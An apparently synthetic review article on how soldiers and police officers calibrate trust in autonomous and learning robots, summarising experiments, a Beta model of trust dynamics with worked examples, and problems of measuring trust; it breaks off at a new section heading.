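# Trust and Adaptation Between People and Learning Robots in Policing and Defence

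## Police and military robots that learn, and what trusting them means

Police forces and armies send robots into places where a person might be shot or blown up. Many of these robots are remote-controlled, but some now steer themselves, pick out possible targets and recommend what to do next, and a few change their behaviour as they gain experience. People working with such robots must decide, often in seconds, whether to rely on them. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have long treated that decision as partly a matter of trust. Trusting a robot too much or too little can get somebody hurt. The right level of trust is harder to judge when a robot learns, because its behaviour may change after an operator has judged it correctly.

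### One soldier and three machines

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and Shi (2023) used a video-game engine to have 54 university students play a soldier searching a town for gunmen, house by house. Before the soldier enters each house, a drone scans it and reports the chance that someone armed is inside. A program then recommends either walking straight in or sending for an armoured robot first. The robot takes about 15 seconds to deploy and gives full protection. Without it, a soldier who meets a gunman loses 5 points of health. If the house is empty, going in alone does no harm and saves the time. A mission covers 40 houses, so calling the robot at every door would add about ten minutes.

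The soldier relies on the drone's scan for a number, on the armoured robot for cover and on the program for advice. The advice is the hardest to check because the soldier never sees the prior information that the program also has about the houses. After each house, the students used a slider to show how much they trusted the recommendations, so the scores mainly measure trust in the program rather than in the armour or the scan.

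The program also has to estimate how likely the soldier is to follow its advice, since advice can't protect anyone if the soldier ignores it. This estimate resembles trust but falls short of it, because the program has nothing to lose.

Even when a program's estimate of the danger is exactly right, a soldier can have good reason to reject its advice. Suppose the chance of a gunman is one in five. A soldier who walks in alone then loses one point of health on average, while using the armoured robot always adds 15 seconds. The better choice depends on how many seconds a point of health is worth. A soldier in a hurry may use a quite different figure from the program's, and so can reject its advice at every door even when both have the facts right.

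Bhat and Shi call the scene a simplification. They modelled it on SQUAD-X, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which people on foot receive recommendations from air and ground robots. A real squad has far more than two options at a door. The students could also lose five points but could not be hurt, which matters because vulnerability is part of the definition of trust.

### What is in use and on trial

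The US Army's robotic combat vehicles were at first almost entirely remote-controlled. The Army had planned for five soldiers in one control vehicle to run two robots, with one soldier driving the control vehicle and two operating each robot. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that testing showed the early robots would probably need more people, although they were meant to spare soldiers.

Since then the Army has moved towards formations that mix crewed vehicles, ground robots and drones. Military Times reports that soldiers and companies at Fort Bragg recently practised breaching an obstacle with autonomous trucks, mine detection, drone swarms and an anti-drone turret that needs a person's authorisation to act. The Army Research Laboratory has also put 13 soldiers through a two-week simulation of a mixed formation. In October 2026 the acting Army secretary ordered a new command to bring such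 systems into service, with the priority types due to be fielded by fiscal 2028. The Army wants robots that need less supervision because a brigade can't add many if each one needs a soldier steering it all the time. Combat experience is still behind these plans. Ukraine uses ground robots to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, but most of them remain remotely operated or have only limited autonomy.

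DARPA's off-road vehicles go furthest in autonomy. The programme behind them, RACER, produced driving software that works on different vehicles without GPS or pre-mapped routes. On 15 October 2026, four of these vehicles hunted for targets together at Fort Knox, Kentucky. OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* describes the test, drawing on the Army's account. An operator received a simulated tip from satellite imagery and assigned the mission. The lead vehicle drove up a track while the other three waited, detected a possible target partway up a hill, and stopped for orders. Two more vehicles came up to cover it, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 275 metres away. The operator received a cropped image of each detection from the robot's sensors. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes DARPA's technical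 adviser, who said the vehicles moved and detected targets autonomously but a human made the decision to fire. DARPA planned another test in December, this time with serving soldiers.

Descriptions differ on how autonomous this makes the vehicles. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) uses the heading "No Babysitter Needed" for its account of a November 2025 exercise in which soldiers of a reconnaissance squadron sent the vehicles on long-range scouting. An Army caption by Davis (2025), in *RACER Autonomy Enhances 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise*, calls a sister vehicle, which hauled a mine-clearing charge to its firing point, "semi-autonomous". Both descriptions are fair, because the vehicles drive themselves but still need people for the mission and the weapon.

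CODiAQ, a four-legged robot with interchangeable weapons including a grenade launcher and a 12-gauge shotgun, divides the work in much the same way. One operator controls the robot with a hand controller while it handles its own walking and navigation, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal. AI software helps with targeting. The maker, Skyborne Technologies, describes the operator as "in the loop" and does not mention the robot learning from use. In May 2026 the US Department of War cleared CODiAQ for operational tests and combat evaluations. Taylor (2026) reports in *Armed robotic quadruped to undergo special operations evaluations* that several units within US Special Operations Command and an unnamed foreign ally asked for the evaluations. Skyborne (2026) puts the contract at $6.5 million for 14 robots and 28 weapon payloads, with live-fire training planned for October.

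Police machines are mostly simpler. A bomb-disposal robot doesn't learn and is almost entirely remote-controlled. A technician watches its camera pictures and steers its tracks and arm. These robots haven't always been very dependable either. *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams* (Ososky, Schuster and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2005 review of ground robots, including the Talon and PackBot, which found only 6 to 20 hours of work between failures, though those figures are now old. Police robot dogs have more autonomy. They keep their balance and climb stairs by themselves while an officer chooses where they go. Any machine learning used to develop their walking happened before delivery, so officers receive a finished product.

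Police autonomy is growing fastest in drones sent ahead of officers. Under "drone as first responder" schemes, a department flies a drone to an emergency call before a patrol car gets there. US departments need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to automate such flights. Using the agency's figures, Lipton (2026) found in *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* that the FAA granted 976 of these waivers between 2018 and April 2025, when it simplified the procedure, and more than 976 in the ten months to February 2026. By then over 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies held one. A waiver is only a permission, so fewer agencies than that will be flying drones. In a trial, Orlando's police sent out drones more than 900 times between October 2025 and June 2026, by the chief's count in Police1's *'Keep our community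 safe'* (2026).

Newer first-responder drones launch automatically from a rooftop dock and fly to the address, so one operator can oversee several, according to TechSpot's *First-responder drones are spreading rapidly across the US*. The operator's job has shifted from flying the drones to monitoring them. In Dearborn, Michigan, the drones can arrive in about two and a half minutes. None of this requires the drones to learn on the job.

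### Four ways a robot's behaviour can change

Makers and journalists use "adaptive" for several different things, and an operator needs to tell them apart.

The most common kind of adaptation is reacting to terrain. MilitarySpot's *Army tests autonomous tactical vehicle* describes an off-road vehicle called ULTRA that detects changes in the ground and alters its course to find a clear path. RACER vehicles build their own maps as they advance, according to Digi24's *Pentagonul testează roboți de război care vânează ținte în grup, fără GPS*. The software that picks the route stays the same even as the route changes. A vehicle sent over the same ground in the same conditions should therefore do roughly the same thing, so what an operator learns about it still applies days later.

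A robot can also adapt to its operator. In one version of the house search, the program tracks which recommendations the soldier accepts, infers how much the soldier values health relative to time, and adjusts its advice. Two soldiers with different priorities would then get different advice at the same door. Bhat and Shi also tested a version that learns the soldier's priorities but keeps pursuing its own, which shows that learning about a person and adapting to that person are separate steps. So far, this kind of adaptation is confined to the laboratory. The nearest Army work is probably the natural-language control that the Army Research Laboratory showed in August 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, it lets soldiers direct air and ground robots in ordinary words while the software interprets what they intend, which is still some way short of adapting to the individual soldier.

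At least one military programme has vehicles that learn between missions. DARPA says that RACER can retrain an autonomy model for a new environment in a day, a process that normally takes weeks. This is useful for a unit that has just arrived in unfamiliar country, but it also means that a vehicle that avoided a muddy slope on Tuesday might cross it on Thursday, though it looks the same.

Manufacturers can also change a robot through software updates, which may have nothing to do with the robot's own experience. TechSpot reports that Flock Safety quietly added licence-plate reading to its police drones in 2025, but doesn't make clear whether drones already in service received the feature as software. If they did, officers who had learned to judge the drones as flying cameras then had drones that also identified cars, with an error rate the officers had no experience of.

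In the strict sense, an adaptive robot is one whose behaviour changes with experience, with its operator or through updates. A robot that only reacts to terrain is not adaptive, even if it drives well. By this definition, most robots that police and soldiers use today are either not adaptive or adapt only when the manufacturer changes them.

### Trust, reliance and the two errors

The standard definition of trust in this field, from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), is the operator's attitude that the machine will help achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the operator is vulnerable. Reliance is what the operator then does, such as following the machine's advice or leaving a detection unchecked. Lee and See connect the two with a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention becomes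 behaviour if circumstances allow.

How much soldiers trust a robot often doesn't match whether they use it. A soldier may trust an armoured robot completely and still go in without it because the mission is nearly out of time. Ososky and colleagues point out that a soldier might always choose to let a robot attempt a bomb disposal, however confident that soldier is of doing the job by hand, because the alternative is to walk up to the bomb. How often bomb squads use their robots is therefore a poor measure of trust, since use would be very high almost regardless of what the technicians think of them.

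Trustworthiness is how well the robot actually does its current task in the current conditions. Trust calibration means both the match between trust and trustworthiness and the process of achieving it. Over-trust is more trust than the robot's performance warrants, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is less.

Lee and See add two refinements that matter a good deal for robots, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose a drone finds 95 per cent of hidden people by day and 60 per cent at night, and its operator trusts it only slightly less after dark. The operator's trust might be about right on average but far too high at night. Specificity can be functional or temporal. An operator with functionally specific trust could rely on a RACER vehicle's driving and doubt its target detection. Temporally specific trust keeps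 up with moment-to-moment changes in capability, which is difficult when a robot is retrained or updated.

An older pair of terms describes the behaviour that goes with the two errors. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance on automation misuse and its neglect disuse. Misuse, they warn, can result in failures of monitoring and in biased decisions. It can also go unnoticed for a long time, because an operator who has stopped checking pays nothing for it until the machine is wrong. (They have a third term, abuse, for managers and designers who automate a job without considering what it does to the people left in it. An Army that planned two robots for five soldiers and then needed more might recognise the problem.)

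Lee and See's examples are civilian. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite error and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

A soldier could repeat the ship's error. An operator in a set-up like the one at Fort Knox might find a real target in each of forty cropped images, then approve a shot on the forty-first at a glance. But a cropped image leaves out most of the target's surroundings, and forty good detections on a Kentucky hillside are weak evidence that the next one, in a village, will be right. Similarly, a police officer might stop a car because a drone's plate reader flagged it, without reading the plate. Whether that counts as over-trust depends on how often the plate reader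 is wrong, which an officer cannot know in the first week after an update.

Real examples of under-trust, which means trusting a machine less than it deserves, are easier to find, or at least people discuss them more readily. Soldiers who have not trained with a robot may hesitate to use it under pressure and end up leaving it behind, according to a 2025 article on military robots from the Buccino Leadership Institute at Seton Hall University. Police1's *The evolution of law enforcement drones* reports that many police agencies dismissed early drones as "toys". That account deserves some suspicion, because it appeared in a series sponsored by a drone vendor, and sellers are inclined to call any refusal under-trust. The same article also reports that early aircraft were expensive and the rules complicated. A chief who turned down an expensive drone that could legally do very little may have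 trusted it as much as it deserved.

### Teammate or tool

People who work on military robots disagree about whether to call the robots teammates, and the choice of word changes what a soldier is supposed to trust.

The Buccino Leadership Institute supports treating robots as teammates, with little reservation. Its article urges leaders to repeat that robots are part of the team and "not just tools to be discarded when inconvenient", because soldiers won't rely on a machine their commanders treat as a distraction. It also argues that matching trust to a fixed level of capability works for static automation, but that trust in a robot that learns has to develop continuously, as it does between people. The U.S. Army sometimes uses similar language. Its article *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* reports that crew members and AI agents showed "trust and cohesion" in a simulated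 gunnery vehicle. By Lee and See's definition, the AI agents can't be trusting the soldiers, because trust involves vulnerability and an AI agent in a simulation is not vulnerable to anything. The Army's researcher describes the study more modestly, as an attempt to find measures of team trust that later studies could use.

A better argument for "teammate" comes from the work itself. A soldier who loses radio contact with a robot can no longer steer it. The soldier has to predict what it will do, and the robot must already have interpreted the order as intended. People work the same way with colleagues they can't see. Ososky and colleagues borrow a scheme from research on human teams, in which members need knowledge of their equipment, the task, how the team divides its work, and one another. They argue that an autonomous robot belongs under both equipment and team members.

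Field trials give this view partial support. Williams (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, reports 16 search missions in which robots looked for objects such as drills, climbing rope and mannequins standing in for survivors. Robots with human operators found more objects and covered more ground than robots working alone. But the operators spent about 70 per cent of the time directing autonomous robots, which is closer to supervision than to partnership. They also came to trust the robots more after watching them work alone, even though they reported that the robots' behaviour was not always understandable. Trust that grows without understanding is undesirable whether the robot is treated as a teammate or a tool.

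One argument for calling the robot a tool is that an army sends it to the bomb or the doorway because it is expendable. A soldier who hesitates to lose it defeats that purpose. Ososky and colleagues repeat the story of a soldier in Iraq who ran across a battlefield under machine-gun fire to "rescue" his robot. People form such attachments on very little evidence. In one study that the same paper cites, viewers rated robots with spider-like legs as more aggressive than robots with two legs, wheels or treads. Telling soldiers that the robot is one of them adds to this existing tendency. Responsibility is another reason to call the robot a tool. At Fort Knox a person had to approve the shot, and a person who thinks of the robot as a colleague with a view of its own may find it easier to defer to it.

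If the robot is a tool, the operator trusts each of its functions according to how well it works. For example, an operator stops using a detector in rain if it is wrong too often in rain. If the robot is a teammate, the operator is also supposed to trust its intentions, which Ososky and colleagues describe as confidence that the robot is not deceptive and will act for the team's goals. This kind of trust is more forgiving, so it can help a team get past a single failure, but it can also keep people relying on a machine that has been failing for weeks.

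The tool view is more convincing on loyalty and blame, but it wrongly assumes that ability is the only thing to judge. The program in the house search may put too little weight on the soldier's health, and better estimates of danger won't fix that. The soldier also needs to know the program's goals, which people usually consider when judging colleagues but seldom when judging equipment.

Ososky and colleagues suggest working animals as a model for trust in robots. A handler knows what a dog is good at and where it is useless, mostly from working with it for a long time, and doesn't confuse the dog with a person. The comparison is good for a robot that stays the same, but less so for a drone whose manufacturer can change its abilities overnight, because a dog's abilities change over years.

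## How an operator's trust forms and how it is measured

A soldier, unlike a dog handler, may receive an unfamiliar robot in the morning and have to rely on it that afternoon, and will trust it to some degree before it has done anything. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people who had only read a short document about a construction robot reported average trust of 65.3. A successful delivery raised the average to 76.5, and the failure after it brought it down to 57.0, below the starting point. (The robot showed a happy face after the success, so part of the rise may be due to the face.)

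### Trust before the first use

Swift trust is the provisional confidence that people extend to strangers when a team forms on the spot, as emergency crews often do. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, apply the idea to robots and trace an operator's swift trust to four sources. These are the operator's own character, the surroundings, the robot's surface features and "imported information", meaning whatever the operator already believes about this kind of robot or the people responsible for it. For example, a firefighter may trust a robot they have never seen before because the fire service supplied it or because it has a certificate.

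Soldiers probably also trust a new robot more when someone of high rank, such as a colonel, recommends it. None of these influences depends on how well the robot works, so soldiers can over-trust a bad robot on the first day because it came from a respected unit, or avoid a good one because the last robot from the same supplier broke down.

Colleagues' opinions may also affect an operator's trust, though there is little evidence. *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams* (Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a nurse whose distrust of an AI team member may lower a doctor's trust in it. The paper's literature search returned 186 articles, but only four dealt with mutual or team-wide trust, and only two of those reported experiments. A sergeant who calls a robot junk in front of the squad probably lowers everyone's trust in it, but this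 is still mostly a guess.

A person's general trust in machines seems to influence where their trust in a particular machine starts more than how it changes. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked 75 adults how far they trusted machines in general, then had them do 40 trials of a memory task with a computer aid, which took most of them about nine minutes. At the end, each extra point of general trust still went with 0.45 extra points of trust in the aid, while each extra percentage point of accuracy went with 1.32. General trust had no detectable effect on how much people's trust changed after a single trial.

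Across many experiments, operators' trust has been more strongly correlated with the robot's performance than with their own personal characteristics. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues in which the correlation with trust was 0.60 for performance, 0.45 for the robot's other attributes, such as how openly it signals what it is doing, and 0.22 for personal characteristics. Kalluri gives two different counts of the studies behind these figures, so they are best treated as approximate.

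When people know little about a robot, they can judge it by its appearance. Human-like features tend to raise trust, but Webb and Hunt point out that robots in security, defence and emergency work are nearly always non-humanoid, so operators have to rely on movement, lights, sounds and distance instead. In a trial by Webb, Hunt and their colleagues, people searched a large room with two rovers and said that a robot that stayed near them became "part of the team". But when the researchers cut communications, a robot that stood nearby and did not respond made people more frustrated.

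### A security robot that nobody could check

Researchers in the United States ran a simulation in which people had little more than first impressions to rely on. The 118 participants, all psychology students, each played a soldier who travelled ahead of a motorcade with a robot partner and stopped at 24 places to look for threats. At each stop they studied the scene for about 20 seconds. The robot then sent a text message that labelled the place safe or threatening and gave a reason. The students rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in the assessment and how likely they were to act on the robot's recommendation.

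The researchers varied how dangerous each street looked. A calm scene had new buildings and one suspicious object, while an alarming one had broken windows, smoke or abandoned packages, and people who seemed ready to riot. The robot labelled seven of the eight calm scenes safe and seven of the eight alarming ones threatening. Of the eight scenes in between, it labelled four safe and four threatening. Half the students read physical reasons for the robot's labels, such as an X-ray image of a weapon, and the rest read psychological reasons, such as agitated speech or a facial temperature that suggested stress.

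Average trust was about 3.5 in both groups, though the researchers had expected people to trust the physical reasons more. Trust depended instead on whether the robot's verdict fitted the look of the street. It was around 4 when the verdict fitted and around 2.5 when it didn't.

This is reasonable up to a point, since a threat is more likely in a street full of smoke and angry people. But a robot is most useful when it detects something a person can't see, such as a weapon under a coat on a quiet street, and people trusted it least in that situation. Only one scene was of this kind, which is too little evidence for a firm conclusion. In that scene, seven people stood near a bus stop among office buildings, and the robot reported a threat. Trust was low in both groups, though somewhat higher when the reason given was an X-ray image than when it was a voice the students couldn't hear.

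The students never found out whether the robot was right, so their ratings show how plausible each verdict seemed, but not whether they trusted the robot too much or too little. The students were also in no danger, and such streets might look different to a police officer who has walked them.

The attitudes students reported beforehand were linked to trust mainly when the robot gave psychological reasons. In that group, general willingness to rely on robots correlated with trust at 0.44, compared with 0.07 in the group that read physical reasons. A second analysis did not confirm this difference, but it confirmed a similar one for confidence in robots that judge people's state of mind. Operators probably have firmer ideas about what an X-ray camera can do than about whether a machine can recognise hostile intent, so they rely on their general feelings about robots when judging the latter.

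### What each success and failure does

Once a robot starts working, the operator can base trust on its results. Yang and colleagues measured trust after each result in an experiment where an aid helped people with a memory task. Participants looked at 150 pictures and later had to pick, in each of 40 pairs, the picture they had seen. After each first guess, the aid recommended left or right. The participant then made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and set a trust slider from 0 to 100. Depending on the group, the aid was right in 70, 80 or 90 per cent of trials.

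Wrong recommendations lowered trust more than correct ones raised it, and the size of the change also depended partly on the person's first guess and whether they kept it. Trust rose by an average of 1.2 points when the aid agreed with a correct guess and 1.9 when it corrected a wrong one. It fell by an average of 3.7 points when the aid was wrong but the person kept their correct answer, and 5.0 when the wrong recommendation led them to abandon it.

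An officer may well judge a drone in the same way. For example, a drone might wrongly report that a house is empty. If the officer goes in carefully anyway and nobody is hurt, the officer will probably lose less trust in the drone than if somebody is hurt, although the report was equally wrong in both cases.

Yang and colleagues draw three regularities from this and earlier work. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) calls them continuity, negativity bias and stabilization. Continuity means that trust changes gradually, so trust after a task depends heavily on trust before it. Negativity bias means that failures change trust more than successes do. Stabilization means that trust settles with repeated use of the same machine. The first two were already visible in a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, in which people ran a simulated pasteurising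 plant over three days. Their trust in a pump rose slowly while it worked and dropped sharply at each of its two faults.

### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, put these regularities into a short formula. They describe trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, here *a* and *b*. One can think of *a* as the operator's running total of good experience with the robot and *b* as the total of bad experience. Mean trust is

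*a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds *ws* to *a*, and each failure adds *wf* to *b*. If an operator gives failures more weight than successes, *wf* is larger than *ws*. The starting values of *a* and *b* represent everything that influenced the operator's trust beforehand, including general attitudes to machines and the colonel's recommendation.

Suppose an operator starts with *a* = 6 and *b* = 4, so trust is 6/10, or 0.60. Each success adds *ws* = 1 to *a*, and each failure adds *wf* = 2 to *b*. The robot does ten tasks and gets eight right, which brings *a* to 14 and *b* to 8. Trust is now 14/22, or 0.64, compared with the robot's success rate of 0.80.

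More experience hardly helps. If *r* is the share of tasks that the robot gets right, trust approaches

*r* × *ws* / (*r* × *ws* + (1 − *r*) × *wf*)

as the tasks add up, because the starting values become negligible beside the totals. For this robot the result is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 0.67. The operator could work with it for years and still trust it 13 points less than its success rate. With equal weights, trust would settle at 0.80. In this model, then, weighting failures more heavily leaves lasting under-trust, and the gap is wider for a mediocre robot than for a very good one. With the same weights, trust in a robot that is right 60 per cent of the time settles at 0.43, while trust in one that is right 95 per cent of the time settles at 0.90.

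Whether the operator is mistaken is debatable. A missed gunman does more harm than a correct all-clear does good, so a soldier might sensibly count the miss double. But the resulting number is no longer an estimate of how often the robot is right, so comparing it with 80 per cent is a little unfair.

Under this formula, an early failure also lowers trust more than a late one. This operator's trust drops from 0.60 to 0.50 if the first task fails, but only from 0.66 to 0.64 if the failure comes after 50 tasks, 40 of which went well, because each new result is by then a small part of the total. In Guo and Yang's data, most people's trust likewise moved around at first and then steadied.

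However, the order of the results doesn't change the final level of trust. If both failures come first, trust falls to 0.43 and the eight successes then raise it to 0.64. If both failures come last, trust climbs to 0.78 and then falls to the same 0.64. A real soldier whose trust has fallen to 0.43 might leave the robot in the truck and never see the successes that would have raised it. Guo and Yang's model can't represent this because its operator sees every result.

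They also treat each result as either a success or a failure that is known at once, but a police drone operator who gets an all-clear on a back garden and moves on may never learn whether somebody was hiding there. They also assume the robot's ability stays constant, which excludes any robot that learns.

### Do people really overweight failures?

Trust can fall further after a failure than it rises after a success, even if the operator gives both the same weight. If *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, trust is 0.80. With both weights set to 1, a success raises it to 9/11, or 0.82, and a failure lowers it to 8/11, or 0.73. The failure moves trust four times as far because trust was already high and had more room to fall. The drops in Yang and colleagues' experiment were roughly three times the size of the rises, but most people's trust was fairly high, so that ratio alone is weak evidence that they gave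 failures more weight.

Final trust levels are better evidence. If people had weighted successes and failures equally, their trust should have moved towards the aid's accuracy. Average trust after the last trial was lower, at 56.6 for the aid that was right 70 per cent of the time, 73.8 for the 80 per cent aid and 81.6 for the 90 per cent aid. Under the long-run formula, these averages imply that a failure counted for between 1.4 and 2 times as much as a success. This estimate is rough because 40 trials are not the long run and a slider setting is not a probability, but it suggests that the bias is real and smaller than the raw drops make it look.

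Guo and Yang reached a similar conclusion by fitting their model to 39 people who had each done 100 trials with four simulated drones. The weights differed from person to person, but *wf* was generally larger. To test the model, they fitted it to a person's first ten trust ratings and one in every ten after that, then compared its predictions with the person's actual ratings. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models.

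Guo and Yang divide the 39 participants into three types. The formula describes the "Bayesian decision makers" well, who revise their trust in line with the evidence. It doesn't fit the four "disbelievers", who reported almost no trust from beginning to end whatever the drones did, or the "oscillators", whose trust swung widely. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) found the same types in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*. Their disbelievers were less extroverted and less agreeable than the others and expected less of the robot.

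An army might want to identify disbelievers before it assigns anyone a robot. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, used a survey of personality and attitudes to predict the trust types of 130 people, and were right 70 per cent of the time. Disbelievers tended to score high on neuroticism and, as in the earlier study, to expect little of the technology.

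### Asking people and watching them

All these trust scores come from asking people. According to *When Robots Say No* (2025), researchers typically ask before and after a mission but seldom during it. An operator whose trust collapsed halfway through and then recovered would have the same scores as one whose trust never changed.

Measured trust also depends on which questions are asked. After the last trial, Yang and colleagues gave their participants two standard questionnaires. One has 12 items, including whether the aid is deceptive and whether it has integrity. The other has eight items and focuses more on performance, including how predictable the aid is and how much people can count on it. The average scores, all on a scale of 0 to 100, were quite different.

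| Accuracy of the aid | Slider after the last trial | 12-item questionnaire | 8-item questionnaire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

The security-robot simulation had a similar problem. The students' ratings during the patrol and their answers to a trust questionnaire afterwards correlated at only 0.50, although both were meant to measure trust in the same robot.

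Operators don't want to fill in forms during a dangerous search, and Webb and Hunt leave pop-up surveys out of their plans for real missions. The alternative is to infer trust from behaviour. In each ten-second trial, Chung and Yang's participants had to keep a drifting circle on target with a joystick and look for a person in four drone photographs, but they could see only one of the two displays at a time. A detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" at the start of the trial. Participants could either act on the announcement without opening the photographs, which Chung and Yang call blind following, or check for themselves. The disbelievers were the least likely to follow blindly, so what people reported was at least related to what they did.

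But people also skip checks for reasons unrelated to trust. The joystick task was worth up to 10 points per trial and the photographs only 5, so a participant who doubted the detector might still have decided that checking wasn't worth the time. Chung and Yang sorted people into types by their reported trust alone, partly because workload and self-confidence also affect behaviour.

An operator's self-confidence can change how much they rely on automation even when their trust in it stays the same. In earlier experiments that Yang and colleagues cite, people used automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. A hypothetical operator rates their trust in a drone's detector at 70 throughout a shift. When fresh, they rate their confidence in their own eye at 85 and check every image. After ten hours, that confidence has fallen to 50, and they let the detector decide. A questionnaire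 would show no change in trust, but a record of the operator's checks would suggest that trust had risen sharply.

Agreement with a robot's advice is an even looser measure of trust, because the advice often matches what people would have done anyway. In Bhat and Shi's model of the house search, a soldier with a trust of 0.6 who would have chosen the recommended option 70 per cent of the time unaided follows the advice 88 per cent of the time. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues point out that a person with little trust may ignore the robot or deliberately do the opposite of what it recommends.

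Researchers have also tried eye-tracking and body sensors. Webb and Hunt cite work that links trust to how long people look at things and how wide their pupils are. But people may look at something for a long time because they feel secure or because they feel uncertain. Webb and Hunt also mention heart rate as a possible sign of trust, but also of danger in the surroundings. In a house with a gunman, danger would presumably affect heart rate far more than anything else. Such measures also require people to wear sensors, which a team that formed an hour ago is unlikely to have.

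Movement may be more practical to track. In the trial with the two rovers, the researchers used an ultrasound system to track 22 people and the robots across about 200 square metres. They deliberately interrupted communications and surveyed people's trust before and after the mission. Changes in a person's trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. One participant said of the interruption, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." Webb and Hunt suggest that falling synchrony could give early warning of falling trust, even when the robot has made no obvious mistake. It is too early to rely on this, because the trial was small and a correlation doesn't show whether moving together builds trust or results from it. A soldier who is keeping behind cover may also be out of step with a robot for reasons unrelated to trust.

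### Calibration error, resolution and specificity

Calibration error is the gap between trust and trustworthiness when both are measured on the same scale. On the slider, Yang and colleagues' participants under-trusted the 70 per cent aid by 13.4 points, the 80 per cent aid by 6.2 and the 90 per cent aid by 8.4. On the 12-item questionnaire, the same people's errors were 19.4, 25.9 and 25.1. Their trust can hardly have fallen by up to 20 points in the few minutes between the two measurements. A score of 80 on items about deception and integrity does not mean "right 80 per cent of the time". Even the slider only roughly fits a percentage scale, so the size of a calibration error always depends partly on the instrument.

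Some people can also over-trust an aid that their group under-trusts on average. Slider ratings of trust in the 70 per cent aid had a standard deviation of 25.7. Someone one standard deviation above the average would have rated it at about 82, which over-trusts the aid by about 12 points.

The same figures give a rough measure of resolution (how finely trust follows capability). Trust in the 90 per cent accurate aid was higher than trust in the 70 per cent one by 25 points on the slider and about 14 on the 12-item scale, so the slider was more sensitive. Good resolution doesn't guarantee low calibration error, since an operator could trust every robot 20 points too little and still rank them perfectly. Each participant used only one aid, so these figures compare groups and don't show whether one person could tell a good aid from a poor one.

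Chung and Yang's detector shows why functional specificity matters. Its least accurate version was right in 62 of 100 trials. Only 8 of its 44 alarms were real, but 54 of its 56 all-clears were correct, so "Danger" was right 18 per cent of the time and "Clear" 96 per cent. An operator who set a trust slider to 62 would have no calibration error by the usual calculation, yet would trust the alarms 44 points too much and the all-clears 34 points too little. The operator needs a different level of trust for each signal, which a single slider cannot record.

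Settled trust is a problem for temporal specificity, which means keeping up with changes from moment to moment. The operator in the worked example has a trust of 0.66 after 100 tasks at an 80 per cent success rate. If fog then comes in and the drone fails five times in a row, trust in the Beta model falls only to 0.61. A sensible operator would see the fog and stop relying on the drone, but the model includes only successes and failures, not their causes.

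### A simulation in which the worst robot drew the most trust

Kalluri's simulation seems to contradict much of this. It models teams of five people and five robots working through a stream of tasks for about 33 simulated hours, with 50 runs of each of five scenarios. In the scenario with an unreliable robot, the team completed only 33 per cent of its tasks successfully, the lowest rate of the five scenarios, yet average trust was the highest, at 73 out of 100. Kalluri calls this dangerous over-trust and concludes that working for a long time with unreliable automation can inflate trust despite repeated failures.

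No people took part, so the result can only come from the rules and starting values that Kalluri chose, and it comes mostly from the starting values.

| Scenario | Robot reliability | Starting trust | Final trust | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | +3.2 |
| "Optimal" | 82% | 50 | 62.6 | +12.6 |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61.4 | +11.4 |
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | +8.6 |
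| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | +18.2 |

Kalluri set the simulated people's initial trust at 70 for the unreliable robot and 20 for the best one, and the final ranking largely repeats the initial one. But the best robot gained the most trust and the worst gained the least. When Kalluri varied only reliability, more reliable robots drew more trust, with a correlation of 0.59, so unreliability didn't produce trust even within the simulation.

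The rise in trust in a robot with 40 per cent reliability is still odd. In the Beta model, with failures counting one and a half times as much as successes, trust in such a robot would settle at about 0.31. Kalluri used the same ratio. Since two thirds of the tasks failed, losses of trust should have been roughly three times the gains if only results mattered, but they were about half the gains. Something else must have raised trust, most likely the robots' status messages and the joint work. In Kalluri's tests, more communication and more collaboration both raised trust but barely improved task success.

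Real people may be open to the same influence. A robot that reports often and works alongside its operator could earn more trust than its results justify, and that would be worth testing. But Kalluri checked the simulation only against average correlations from the meta-analysis, which it matched on four of eight factors. Kalluri says that the simulation of how trust changes over time remains largely unvalidated, and the claim about the unreliable robot depends on that part of the simulation. Kalluri has published the code, so a simple first check would be to rerun all five scenarios with starting trust at 50.

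## What happens to trust when the robot changes

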